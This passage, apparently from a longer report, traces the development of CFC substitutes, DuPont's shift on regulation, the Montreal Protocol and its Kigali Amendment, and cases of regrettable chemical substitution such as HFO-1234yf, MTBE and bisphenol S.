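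While the United States was preparing its ban, a DuPont spokesman complained that the schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". Hairspray makers had several replacements, but DuPont had been hoping to sell them a less harmful chemical of its own, and they switched too fast for that. An incumbent's claim that no substitute exists may mean that the incumbent doesn't have one to sell.

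### The other uses in 1986

The Rome workshop also went through the other uses one by one, and found much less on offer. (HCFC-22, in the table below, is a close relative of CFCs that does less damage to ozone.)

| Use | Options discussed | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | HCFC-22 for leak testing; another refrigerant, CFC-502, in some shop equipment; recovering gas during repairs | Wider use of HCFC-22 needed new equipment |
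| Car air conditioning | Recovering gas from scrapped units | No replacement gas in production |
| Rigid insulating foam | Burning old foam to destroy the gas | Nothing else insulated as well |
| Flexible foam | Methylene chloride; capturing and reusing the CFC | Poor results in some grades and a possible cancer risk; no full-scale trial of capture yet |
| Electronics cleaning | Chlorinated solvents, petroleum solvents, purified water | Health and fire risks with the solvents; no proof yet that water worked as well |

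A 1986 document listed water-based cleaning as an alternative to CFCs, but AT&T did not announce a version that matched CFCs until January 1988, four months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A later writer who read the list could wrongly conclude that the industry already had an equally good substitute in 1986.

Companies could still have cut emissions without any new chemical. In *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982) examined about 100 ways to do this in uses other than aerosols, including better work practices and products made without CFCs. They judged nine feasible without serious harm to the national economy.

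In *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, Palmer and Quinn (1981), of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that holding American CFC output at its 1980 level would cost the economy $275 million to $342 million, depending on how quickly users adapted. The scarcity would also raise prices, shifting up to about $4 billion, twelve times that cost, from CFC users and their customers to other parts of the economy. Some makers of foam packaging risked going out of business.

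### Known molecules that were not yet products

Chemists knew roughly which compounds could replace CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning. A molecule of CFC-12, the standard refrigerant, has one carbon atom, two chlorines and two fluorines. Replacing one chlorine with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. The hydrogen makes the molecule break down more easily in the lower atmosphere, so much less chlorine from HCFC-22 reaches the ozone layer. HFC-32 contains no chlorine.

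Refrigerator manufacturers still couldn't buy most of these molecules, partly because of toxicity. CFCs had succeeded because they were non-flammable and low in toxicity. Falkner notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that reducing the harm to ozone often meant accepting more toxicity or fewer applications. Testing which candidates were safe would take years.

The next problem was manufacturing, which a DuPont representative at the Rome workshop called the main technical obstacle. Going from a few grams in a laboratory to thousands of tonnes at a tolerable price required new processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars for each substitute. Equipment makers then had to redesign compressors and other parts to suit the new gas.

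DuPont estimated in a September 1986 position statement that all this would take roughly five years, provided there was an incentive. HFC-134a, which the company had identified ten years earlier, was still not in commercial production when governments signed the treaty.

### Why the research stopped

According to Falkner, DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. DuPont and other manufacturers gave up around 1981, when they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

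Further regulation had also become less likely. In 1980 the EPA had proposed extending its controls beyond aerosols, after the National Academy of Sciences forecast that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont helped organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for more regulation, and by 1983 the academy had cut its forecast to 2–4%.

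Later estimates of the price difference varied by source. In Rome, DuPont's representative said substitutes would cost three to six times as much as CFCs, and a European industry representative said eight to ten times. In 1987, a team of experts working for the EPA estimated three to five times. Even the highest estimate would have made little difference to someone buying a refrigerator.

Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of refrigerant. A refrigerant five times as expensive would add $8, or 1.6%, to the refrigerator's price, and one ten times as expensive would add $18, or 3.6%. The $2 is probably too high, since at the 1987 price of $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram it would buy over a kilogram of CFC, more than a household refrigerator's cooling circuit normally holds. However, the example leaves out the cost of redesigning the compressor.

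Most families could have afforded this. But a manufacturer that chose the new gas in 1981 would have paid $8 to $18 more for a refrigerator that cooled no better, while its competitors kept buying Freon. Its customers would have received almost none of the benefit to the ozone layer. So as long as CFCs remained legal and cheap, Heckert could be right that substitutes would never sell, even though they were affordable. A rule that applied to every manufacturer would remove most of the disadvantage.

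### DuPont changes its position

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica had been thinning severely every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists did not yet agree on its cause. CFC production was growing again, by 7% a year in 1983 and 1984, because use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the loss of American aerosols.

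In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling how this growth would affect ozone, and found significant loss under almost every scenario. The EPA was saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the director of the Alliance thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

That September the Alliance and then DuPont endorsed international limits. DuPont conceded very little about the science. It still saw no immediate danger at current emissions, and its statement did not mention the ozone hole. The company argued only that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, and that limiting emissions in the meantime would be prudent.

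In May, DuPont's representative had told the Rome workshop that the company had spent heavily on replacements without success. Four months later, it said it could supply them in about five years. European producers suspected a technical breakthrough, but both statements could be true without one, because the earlier work had been done with no market for replacements and the five-year estimate assumed governments would create one. Dugoua's patent counts don't suggest a breakthrough either.

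Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the change mainly to DuPont's commercial interests, and also to the politics of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. The substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. A price increase that refrigerator buyers would hardly notice could turn a marginal business into a good one. DuPont needed governments to create the market, because customers would not pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs.

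The early American restriction had reduced what DuPont stood to lose, so it made the later restriction easier, much as the 1979 lead limits did with refiners.

Falkner puts more weight on science and on what he calls technological power. In his account, the industry's leaders changed course in response to growing evidence against CFCs, and many observers suspected that DuPont was also gambling on its lead in substitutes. He objects to the view that regulation simply forces companies to innovate. Governments never seriously considered running their own search for substitutes, so they depended on the producers to tell them what was feasible. DuPont's five-year estimate, for example, greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out.

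A third explanation for the industry's support is that the patents on CFCs had expired. Greenpeace quotes Mostafa Tolba, who headed UNEP during the negotiations, citing this as a reason, but DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that it had no influence. The basic patents dated from around 1930 and must have run out decades before 1986, so their expiry can't explain the timing, although it probably helped keep margins thin.

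Thin margins don't explain the timing either. When DuPont stopped its research around 1981, its margins were already poor, it already knew of promising molecules, and the expected price difference was, if anything, smaller. By 1986 the ozone hole had appeared, production was rising and the company expected regulation. This suggests that DuPont needed the prospect of regulation before it would turn its candidates into products. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, called the problem "a chicken-and-egg situation". The comparison covers only one company at two dates, though, and can't separate the threat of regulation from the science behind it. A company with no candidates would also have responded differently to the threat.

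DuPont preferred a transition away from CFCs over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups were pressing for ten. It also wanted a treaty rather than another American law, because American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market through the aerosol ban while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the protocol depended on American negotiators making sure that the Europeans could not gain an advantage again.

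## CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, from 1987

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve them by 1998, but not to phase them out. They also agreed to freeze halons, related gases that contain bromine and are used to put out fires. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. Dugoua calculates from UN data that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade, much more than the 1987 text required.

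### How members tightened the treaty

| Meeting | CFCs in industrial countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze, then a 50% cut by 1998 | Freeze on halons |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Two more solvents added; Multilateral Fund created |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Halon phase-out by 1994; HCFCs and methyl bromide added |

Members can speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds all of them without further ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify. Between 1990 and 2016 members made six adjustments and five amendments, according to Andersen and colleagues.

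The limits apply to a country's total rather than to particular products, with each chemical weighted by how much it damages ozone. A government could therefore start with spray cans and leave refrigerators until the replacement gases were ready.

### Trade restrictions

Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and they threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. Almost all the producing countries had signed, so a country that stayed out would have had trouble buying CFCs and might have lost export markets for its refrigerators and electronics.

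This changes the payoffs in Barrett's theory. In the simplified version with 100 countries, a country outside a ten-member treaty got 10 and would have netted only 1.5 if it joined. If it also loses more than 8.5 in trade by staying out, it does better to join. Each new member then increases the loss for those still outside, because they have fewer countries left to trade with.

The threat of trade restrictions was realistic for some developing countries. Electronics companies working in Thailand found that multinationals making goods for export accounted for 80–90% of the country's use of ozone-depleting solvents. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the Protocol. Trade restrictions don't fully explain this, since poorer countries could also get money by joining.

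### The expert panels

Falkner pointed out that before 1987, governments had depended on CFC producers to tell them what was technically feasible. In 1988 UNEP's Mostafa Tolba set up four panels to advise members on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and he later merged the last two. The organisers of the technology panel recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs and had pledged to stop, and kept the producers' experts out of the first assessment. Engineers who cleaned circuit boards, for example, knew whether a new method worked and had no stake in CFC sales.

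Some panel members could also act on their own advice. One chairman of the halon committee ran the US Air Force's halon phase-out, and the other chaired the committee that set American fire-protection standards for halon. They arranged the research and demonstrations that persuaded users to stop releasing halon in tests and training, which had caused 90% of emissions. Electronics experts showed that water sprinklers could safely protect most equipment. Governments then agreed to end halon production in 1994, two years before any other chemical on the list.

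Andersen and colleagues write that the technology panel's foam committee over-promoted fluorine-based chemicals and that its refrigeration committee was sometimes unfair to hydrocarbons. Stephen Andersen helped to run the panel, so this criticism goes against his own interest.

### The Multilateral Fund

In 1990 the Protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. The incremental cost is the extra cost of switching, after any savings. If a refrigerator factory spends $500,000 converting its production line and the new line saves $100,000 in running costs, the grant might be $400,000. By 2018 the Fund had paid for more than $3 billion of work, an average of a little over $110 million a year.

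Donors gave only enough for countries to meet their deadlines. Andersen and colleagues say that the Fund turned down countries that wanted to cut their use faster. It also gave them little help to limit their use before the deadlines took effect. Use often grew before then, and some countries had to pay for a large part of the reduction themselves. Deducting energy savings from grants may also have weakened the incentive to choose efficient equipment.

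The Fund now pays mainly for replacing the CFC substitutes. In November 2026, members meeting in Kigali agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum covers between 41% and 57% of it. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat calls the sum adequate.

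### Counting patents before and after the treaty

People arguing over whether CFC substitutes came before the Montreal Protocol had relied mainly on negotiators' memories and newspaper reports. Dugoua tried to settle the question by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned the substitutes. She chose 14 molecules, all HCFCs or HFCs, that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 alone has 40), and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one.

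Both counts were low and nearly flat until 1987 and then climbed steeply. The rise could have been part of a general boom in chemical research, so Dugoua compared the CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, an American legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses many of these pollutants in ways similar to the substitutes, but they have nothing to do with ozone. She picked the 28 whose counts had moved most like those of the substitutes before 1987, and measured how much more the substitutes' counts rose afterwards.

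Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than predicted from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. The average for articles rose by about 13 a year, from 2.2. The study reports this increase as 500% in its introduction and 576% in its results section. The rise became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

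This method counts a patent three times if it mentions three substitutes, and 1,234 of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore ran a second analysis that treated the 14 molecules as a single group and counted each patent once. She compared the group with a "synthetic control", a blend of air pollutants weighted to track the substitutes closely up to 1985, and got much smaller estimates.

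| Method | Increase in patents | Increase in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with no comparison group | 551% | 594% |
| Comparison with 28 air pollutants | Almost 400% | 500% or 576% |
| Synthetic control | About 135% | About 177% |

The synthetic-control figures are probably safer to quote, and they still mean that patenting more than doubled. All these numbers come from the June 2023 text of Dugoua's article, which the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted that month and published in 2025.

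### Were companies hiding finished substitutes?

Companies might have developed substitutes in secret around 1980 and filed the patents once the treaty gave them a market. Dugoua reasons that this would have produced a sudden spike in patent filings. Several firms were working on the same molecules, so after September 1987 anyone with a finished process had to patent it quickly or risk losing it to a competitor.

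Monthly patent counts rose gradually over two years, without a spike, and firms that had patented substitutes before the treaty followed much the same path as firms that hadn't. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, filed a few patents within weeks of the treaty that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start in some areas. But most of their patents came after 1989.

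Newcomers also did much of the work of developing substitutes, which histories that concentrate on what DuPont knew in 1986 overlook. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents.

The test is good evidence that companies were not hiding a finished technology, but weaker evidence that signing the treaty started the research. Patents would also have risen gradually from about 1988 if companies had resumed work in 1986, when DuPont and others began to expect regulation. Scientists also established in March 1988 that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. To check whether consumer pressure explains the results, Dugoua looked at six substitutes that consumers never encounter, such as those for large industrial chillers. Patents for nearly all of them rose sharply too. But the new science could also have convinced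 companies that governments would tighten regulation. Dugoua accepts that her estimate covers the combined effect of the treaty, its amendments and national laws.

Patent counts also show only how often inventors mentioned a molecule, not its price or whether anyone bought it. They miss replacements that used no new molecule. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to HFCs, and that other kinds of technology, better containment and doing without accounted for the remaining 85%. The patent study therefore covers invention in the hardest part of the problem, mainly refrigeration, foams and solvents, and leaves out much of how the world stopped using CFCs.

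### The threat of deep cuts

Edward Parson, an environmental law professor who has written a history of the ozone negotiations, thinks the threat of restrictions mattered most. In Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout*, he calls the claim that alternatives were ready before the key decisions "almost entirely wrong". In his account, the companies that used CFCs played a large role. A manufacturer does best to lobby against restrictions while it believes it can keep buying a chemical, but once it believes the chemical is going away, it has to worry about being the last to find a replacement. That worry led to research that made tighter limits look feasible, and when governments adopted those limits, the threat grew.

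After the treaty, carmakers still had no replacement gas for their air conditioners. They jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as they could get it, although it had not finished regulatory approval. With customers waiting, the chemical companies invested long before the treaty would have forced them to. Carmakers also worked with the EPA and others on equipment for recovering CFCs during repairs, and suppliers sold more than $2 billion of it within a year. Starting in 1988, companies including AT&T, Nortel and Seiko Epson pledged to give up CFC solvents.

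These examples come from Andersen and colleagues, who organised some of the events they describe, and Parson uses the history to argue for a phase-out of fossil fuels. Still, the order of events is hard to explain if the substitutes were already available.

The best reply is that the first cuts were easy. Eliminating the remaining CFC sprays would have achieved about two-thirds of a 50% cut, and recycling and more careful use could have supplied much of the rest. Producers also expected to succeed with the harder uses, as DuPont's five-year estimate showed. On this view, governments signed because they knew they could meet the 1987 target at a tolerable price.

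Dugoua concedes most of this. She describes a cost curve that was low and flat for the early reductions, then steep and uncertain, and she calls the Montreal Protocol an agreement whose costs the parties *expected* to be low. But the easy cuts don't explain the complete phase-out. Negotiators tried for a full ban in 1987 but failed against heavy industry lobbying. They agreed to one three years later, after companies had begun serious work on the uses that lacked a substitute.

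Existing substitutes made the first restriction possible, and that restriction helped produce the substitutes that later restrictions relied on. But chemists in 1987 already knew which molecules to work on. The threat of restriction might achieve much less where nobody has a promising candidate.

### Forecast and actual costs

The forecasts focused on the price of the new chemicals, which the EPA's experts estimated in 1987 at three to five times that of CFCs. That price was a poor guide to the cost of the phase-out because most users never bought the new chemicals.

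Suppose CFCs cost $1.50 a kilogram and a substitute costs four times as much. Replacing 100 kilograms one for one adds $450 to the bill. If only 15 kilograms need the substitute, the added cost is $67.50, plus whatever the other users spend on pumps, water-based cleaning or better seals. Some of those users saved money, as spray makers did with hydrocarbons, and Andersen and colleagues report that many replacement products used less energy and were more reliable. The 1987 experts had expected recovery and recycling to cost less than new chemicals.

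The actual cost of the phase-out can't be given as a fraction of the forecast. Andersen and colleagues give no total for what companies spent on redesigning products and converting factories, and the $21 billion in Sunstein's table was an estimate for the 1987 terms, not for a complete phase-out by 1996. Parson says the transition caused "virtually no disruption to consumer markets". That is evidence against industry's predictions of economic collapse, but the costs could still have been large without shoppers noticing.

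### Exemptions

Some uses of CFCs had no alternative, which would have made a deadline for every use hard to agree on. The treaty therefore allowed essential-use exemptions, which are temporary permissions to keep using a banned chemical. Applicants must show that the use is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and that no acceptable alternative exists. Technical experts review each request, and permission lapses unless members renew it.

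This worked well for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug into the lungs. Changing the propellant meant reformulating the medicine, which its maker had to test and get approved before patients could safely switch. The rest of the CFC market was disappearing, so drug companies had good reason to hurry. The most-cited patent in Dugoua's collection is for an aerosol that combines HFC-134a with salbutamol, a common asthma drug.

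Stockpiles prolonged the use of halons because the treaty ended new production but let owners use what they already had. So much halon was left over in 1994 that airlines saw no need to change their fire extinguishers, and Andersen and colleagues accuse the industry of stalling with help from the UN's aviation agency. In 2018, more than two decades after the ban, they reported that the halon committee expected aviation to apply for its first essential-use exemptions once the stocks ran out or became too expensive.

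Exemptions for methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill pests in soil, had a looser test. Industrial countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but a grower could get a "critical-use" exemption if losing it would cause significant market disruption and no economically feasible alternative existed. This test was much easier to meet than one based on health or safety, because almost any phase-out costs somebody money. American strawberry growers kept their exemptions until 2016, though for shrinking amounts. The phase-out did not cover fumigation of traded goods to stop pests from crossing borders.

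The treaty also doesn't limit chemicals that factories use up as feedstock to make other chemicals. Negotiators assumed very little would escape. Feedstock production and imports grew by 66% in the ten years to 2022, according to the campaign group EIA, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that emissions of some of the CFCs involved have been larger than expected. Inside Climate News reports that emissions of five CFCs have risen since the worldwide ban took effect in 2010. Unlike the inhaler makers, feedstock users have never had to apply for renewal or show that they lack an alternative.

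### The ozone layer in 2026

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs already in the air last for decades. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 55 years and CFC-12 about 140.

The size of the Antarctic ozone hole varies a lot with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The American weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather and says long-term recovery is still on track.

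The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. More recent research suggests that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay full recovery by up to ten years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). A summary of the next assessment has been published, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full report will follow at the end of 2026.

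The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. In 2018 scientists reported that air measurements showed emissions had been rising for several years, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back sharply. The air-monitoring network still has large gaps, particularly in the global South, and at the Kigali meeting in November 2026 members failed to agree on terms for countries that might host new stations.

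## Replacements that brought harms of their own

The Montreal Protocol now controls not only CFCs but also two families of their replacements, HCFCs and HFCs. This is an example of regrettable substitution, the replacement of a harmful product with one that proves to have serious harms of its own. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* dates the term to 2011, but the practice is much older. Such substitutions complicate the idea that societies correct a harm once an affordable substitute exists, because the substitute can be nearly as bad.

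### Why it keeps happening

A company that can no longer use a banned chemical usually wants a drop-in substitute. The best candidate tends to be a close relative of the banned chemical, since molecules with similar structures often do the same job in the same machinery, but they often have similar toxic effects too. Tickner, Schifano and colleagues add in *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution* that the search often falls to people who formulate products, who look for something ready-made, while a chemist might design a new molecule.

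Many rules ban single chemicals by name, which leaves closely related ones legal and encourages companies to switch to them. Companies may then test a replacement only for the hazard that got the old chemical banned, and miss other harms. *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) calls this narrow testing a main cause of harmful replacements.

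New chemicals also start with less evidence against them. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the amount of testing a company must do depends on how much it sells. A substance with sales of 1 to 10 tonnes a year may have no data on long-term toxicity or harm to a developing child. If ten new substances share a 90-tonne market equally, all ten can stay in that range.

Dosunmu and colleagues interviewed 31 people from industry, government, universities and other groups, and concluded that regrettable substitution is a failure of regulation as much as of science. Interviews can't show how common such substitutions are. Lists of famous failures can't show this either, since replacements that turn out fine attract little attention. Most uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, for instance, never switched to HFCs and so avoided the refrigerant problems described below.

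Some bad replacements are discovered quickly. In the late 1990s, companies began using 1-bromopropane to replace solvents suspected of causing cancer. Reports of severe nerve damage among workers emerged within months, according to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*. Those workers had heavy exposure and obvious symptoms. When the harm from a replacement is diffuse, discovery can take decades, as it did with the original product.

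### From CFCs to HFOs

Each new generation of refrigerants fixed the fault that most worried regulators at the time. The table compares equal weights of one common gas from each generation. The ozone figures come from the treaty, and the warming figures come from the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

| Gas | Ozone damage (CFC-12 = 1) | Warming over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) | Global controls |
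|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 12,500 | Phase-out |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,960 | Phase-out |
| HFC-134a | About 0 | 1,530 | Phase-down |
| HFO-1234yf | About 0 | Less than 1 | None |

HCFC-22 still carries some chlorine to the ozone layer. HFC-134a has no chlorine, but it traps heat and stays in the air for about 14 years. HFO-1234yf, one of the newer hydrofluoroolefins, has a reactive double bond between two carbon atoms. It breaks down within weeks, so it causes almost no direct warming.

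The warming from HFCs was foreseeable. Andersen and colleagues note that Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, which was an obvious reason to check related fluorinated gases for the same effect. But governments in the late 1980s were mainly trying to save the ozone layer, and HFCs served that purpose.

### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs became a larger problem as their use grew. In *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a set of slides from about 2013, McFarland warned that unregulated growth could cancel the climate benefit of ending CFCs. McFarland was one of the two DuPont scientists who had modelled ozone loss in 1986. As in that year, DuPont favoured restricting an old product when it had a new one to sell. It supported adding HFCs to the treaty and was promoting HFO-1234yf as a replacement.

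Members adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It is a phase-down, so it leaves some HFC use in place indefinitely. The main schedules are:

| Group | Freeze | Cuts below the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | None | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
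| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

A country's baseline is its average HFC use over three reference years plus an allowance for HCFCs. The treaty weights each gas by its warming effect, using slightly older figures than those above, 1,430 for HFC-134a and 675 for HFC-32. A country limited to 1.43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent could use 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a or about 2,100 tonnes of HFC-32. Companies therefore have a reason to choose less harmful HFCs even before the limits get tight.

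A 2006 EU directive had already banned refrigerants with a warming figure above 150 in all new cars from 2017. McFarland's slides listed three options for car air conditioning: HFO-1234yf, another HFC called HFC-152a, and carbon dioxide. Carmakers mostly chose HFO-1234yf, which came closest to a drop-in substitute. The directive's limit covered only warming, and HFO-1234yf was well below it.

### The dispute over trifluoroacetic acid

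When HFO-1234yf breaks down, one carbon atom keeps its three fluorine atoms. The fragment dissolves in cloud droplets and becomes trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which falls in rain. TFA is one of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals". It moves easily through water and soil and hardly breaks down in the environment.

HCFCs and HFCs produce TFA too. Lancaster University's *CFC replacements behind hundreds of thousands of tonnes of global ‘forever chemical’* reports a modelling study that put the total from those gases and some anaesthetics at 335,500 tonnes between 2000 and 2022. But the newer gas, HFO-1234yf, produces more per kilogram than HFC-134a. Holland, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe May Currently See a Greater Influence*, estimate that HFO-1234yf already yields 26–75% as much TFA worldwide as HFC-134a, even though emissions of HFC-134a are about 22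 times larger, according to the University of Bristol's *Replacement ‘climate-friendly’ car refrigerant linked to rising forever chemical pollution in Europe*. On those figures, HFO-1234yf produces very roughly 6 to 16 times as much TFA per kilogram as HFC-134a.

Scientists disagree about how much HFO-1234yf is emitted. Hart, Hossaini and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing and Widespread Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid from Global Emissions of HFO-1234yf*, estimate emissions from car air conditioning at about a third of the global total that Holland and colleagues used. The higher figure came from scaling up European measurements by national income, and Hart and colleagues object that Europe switched earlier than the rest of the world. They calculate that HFO-1234yf accounted for up to 28% of the TFA from CFC replacements in 2024, though their central estimate works out at about 19%. Both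 teams find that the gas matters most in Europe, where Hart and colleagues put its share at up to 56%.

The argument over TFA's health effects is about the difference between hazard, the harm a substance can do at some dose, and risk, the harm it is likely to do at the doses people get. In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee, following a German proposal, recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, which is a finding about hazard. *Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) in food* (2026), by the German government's risk assessment institute (BfR), explains that animal studies found the effect only at doses far above those in the environment. BfR, which helped prepare the proposal, expects no health effects from the levels of TFA now known in food and drinking water.

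Regulators have still become more cautious. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, cut the daily intake it considers safe from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is just under 1 milligram for a 70-kilogram adult. The European Commission will probably take nine to 15 months to act on the new classification, according to a chemist quoted in Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant*.

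The best argument for acting before anyone has shown harm is that TFA accumulates in the environment. People excrete half of what they take in within two or three days, so levels in their bodies would fall quickly if the environment were clean. But nobody has a practical way to remove TFA from the world's water if the safe level turns out to be lower than regulators think.

Industry and campaigners draw opposite conclusions. EPEE, a cooling-industry association, argues for fewer leaks and more recycling under existing EU rules on these gases, according to Climate Control News' *Report examines PFAS emissions* (2026). The EEB, a network of European environmental groups, objects in *Overlap is not duplication* that gaps in EU law still allow the use of up to 40,000 tonnes of PFAS refrigerants and related gases a year. The evidence so far gives little reason to go back to HFC-134a, which warms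 the climate and also produces TFA, and a better reason to use carbon dioxide or hydrocarbons where they work.

### MTBE in groundwater

MTBE, a compound made from methanol and a petroleum gas, is chemically very different from tetraethyl lead, so its failure had a different cause. American refiners began adding it to petrol in 1979 to replace some of the octane lost as they removed lead. Its use grew in the 1990s, after Congress required petrol in the most polluted cities to contain more oxygen to make it burn more cleanly. MTBE contains oxygen, and refiners found it cheap and easy to blend.

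Regulators were focused on air quality, but petrol also leaks from underground tanks. MTBE dissolves in water much more readily than the rest of petrol and breaks down slowly, so it travels further through the ground. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, shut wells that supplied about half of the city's drinking water because MTBE had contaminated them. In 1997 the EPA advised that people could taste or smell MTBE at 20 to 40 micrograms per litre, and considered harm to health unlikely at that level. In 1999 an EPA expert panel reported that 5 to 10% of drinking water supplies in areas using a lot of these additives had detectable amounts of MTBE, though only about 1% had more than 20 micrograms per litre.

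Many states banned or limited MTBE. Congress dropped the oxygen requirement in 2005, and refiners soon replaced MTBE with ethanol, which had been an alternative to lead in the 1920s.

### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard plastics and in the coating on many till receipts. When the printer heats the paper, BPA passes protons to a dye, which changes colour. BPA can also act like the hormone oestrogen. Bisphenol S (BPS) works in receipts too, but Tickner and colleagues warned that its similar structure could make its oestrogen-like activity about as strong as BPA's.

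An EU restriction on BPA in this kind of paper took effect in 2020. By then many substitutes were on the market, and scientists were finding them in people and the environment, according to *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods*. Dosunmu and colleagues say the volumes of BPS and the related BPF rose substantially, though far less was known about their hazards. The European Chemicals Agency has since recommended restricting more than 30 bisphenols, including BPS.

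None of this proves that BPS is worse than BPA. But companies could sell BPS as safer before anyone had good evidence that it was.

### When a flawed replacement is still an improvement

HFC-134a was clearly better than CFC-12. It does almost no damage to ozone and causes about an eighth as much warming per kilogram. If a car's air conditioner holds 630 grams of refrigerant and eventually leaks all of it, the leak warms the climate as much as 7.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the refrigerant is CFC-12, and about 1 tonne if it is HFC-134a. CFC-12's net effect is a little smaller, because losing ozone slightly cools the climate. Total warming also depends on how much people use, and about eight times as much HFC-134a would cause the same warming as CFC-12.

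MTBE was probably an improvement on lead too. Leaded petrol had raised lead levels in Americans' blood, while MTBE mostly gave a small share of water supplies an unpleasant taste. But cleaning up the water was expensive, and refiners could have used more ethanol or installed more isomerisation units instead. A replacement can be better than the old product and still be a poor choice among the available alternatives. Gas and biomass raise similar questions as replacements for coal.

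BPA and BPS may do the same kind of harm to a similar degree. If so, a company that switches from one to the other pays for the change, and its customers gain little or nothing.

### Choosing better replacements

Tickner and colleagues recommend starting the search for a substitute from the job the chemical does. For a till receipt, a chemist could look for a proton donor that is unlikely to behave like oestrogen. A paper manufacturer could look for a printing method that doesn't need a proton donor. A shop could ask whether the customer wants a paper receipt at all. Each step adds options but makes them harder to compare.

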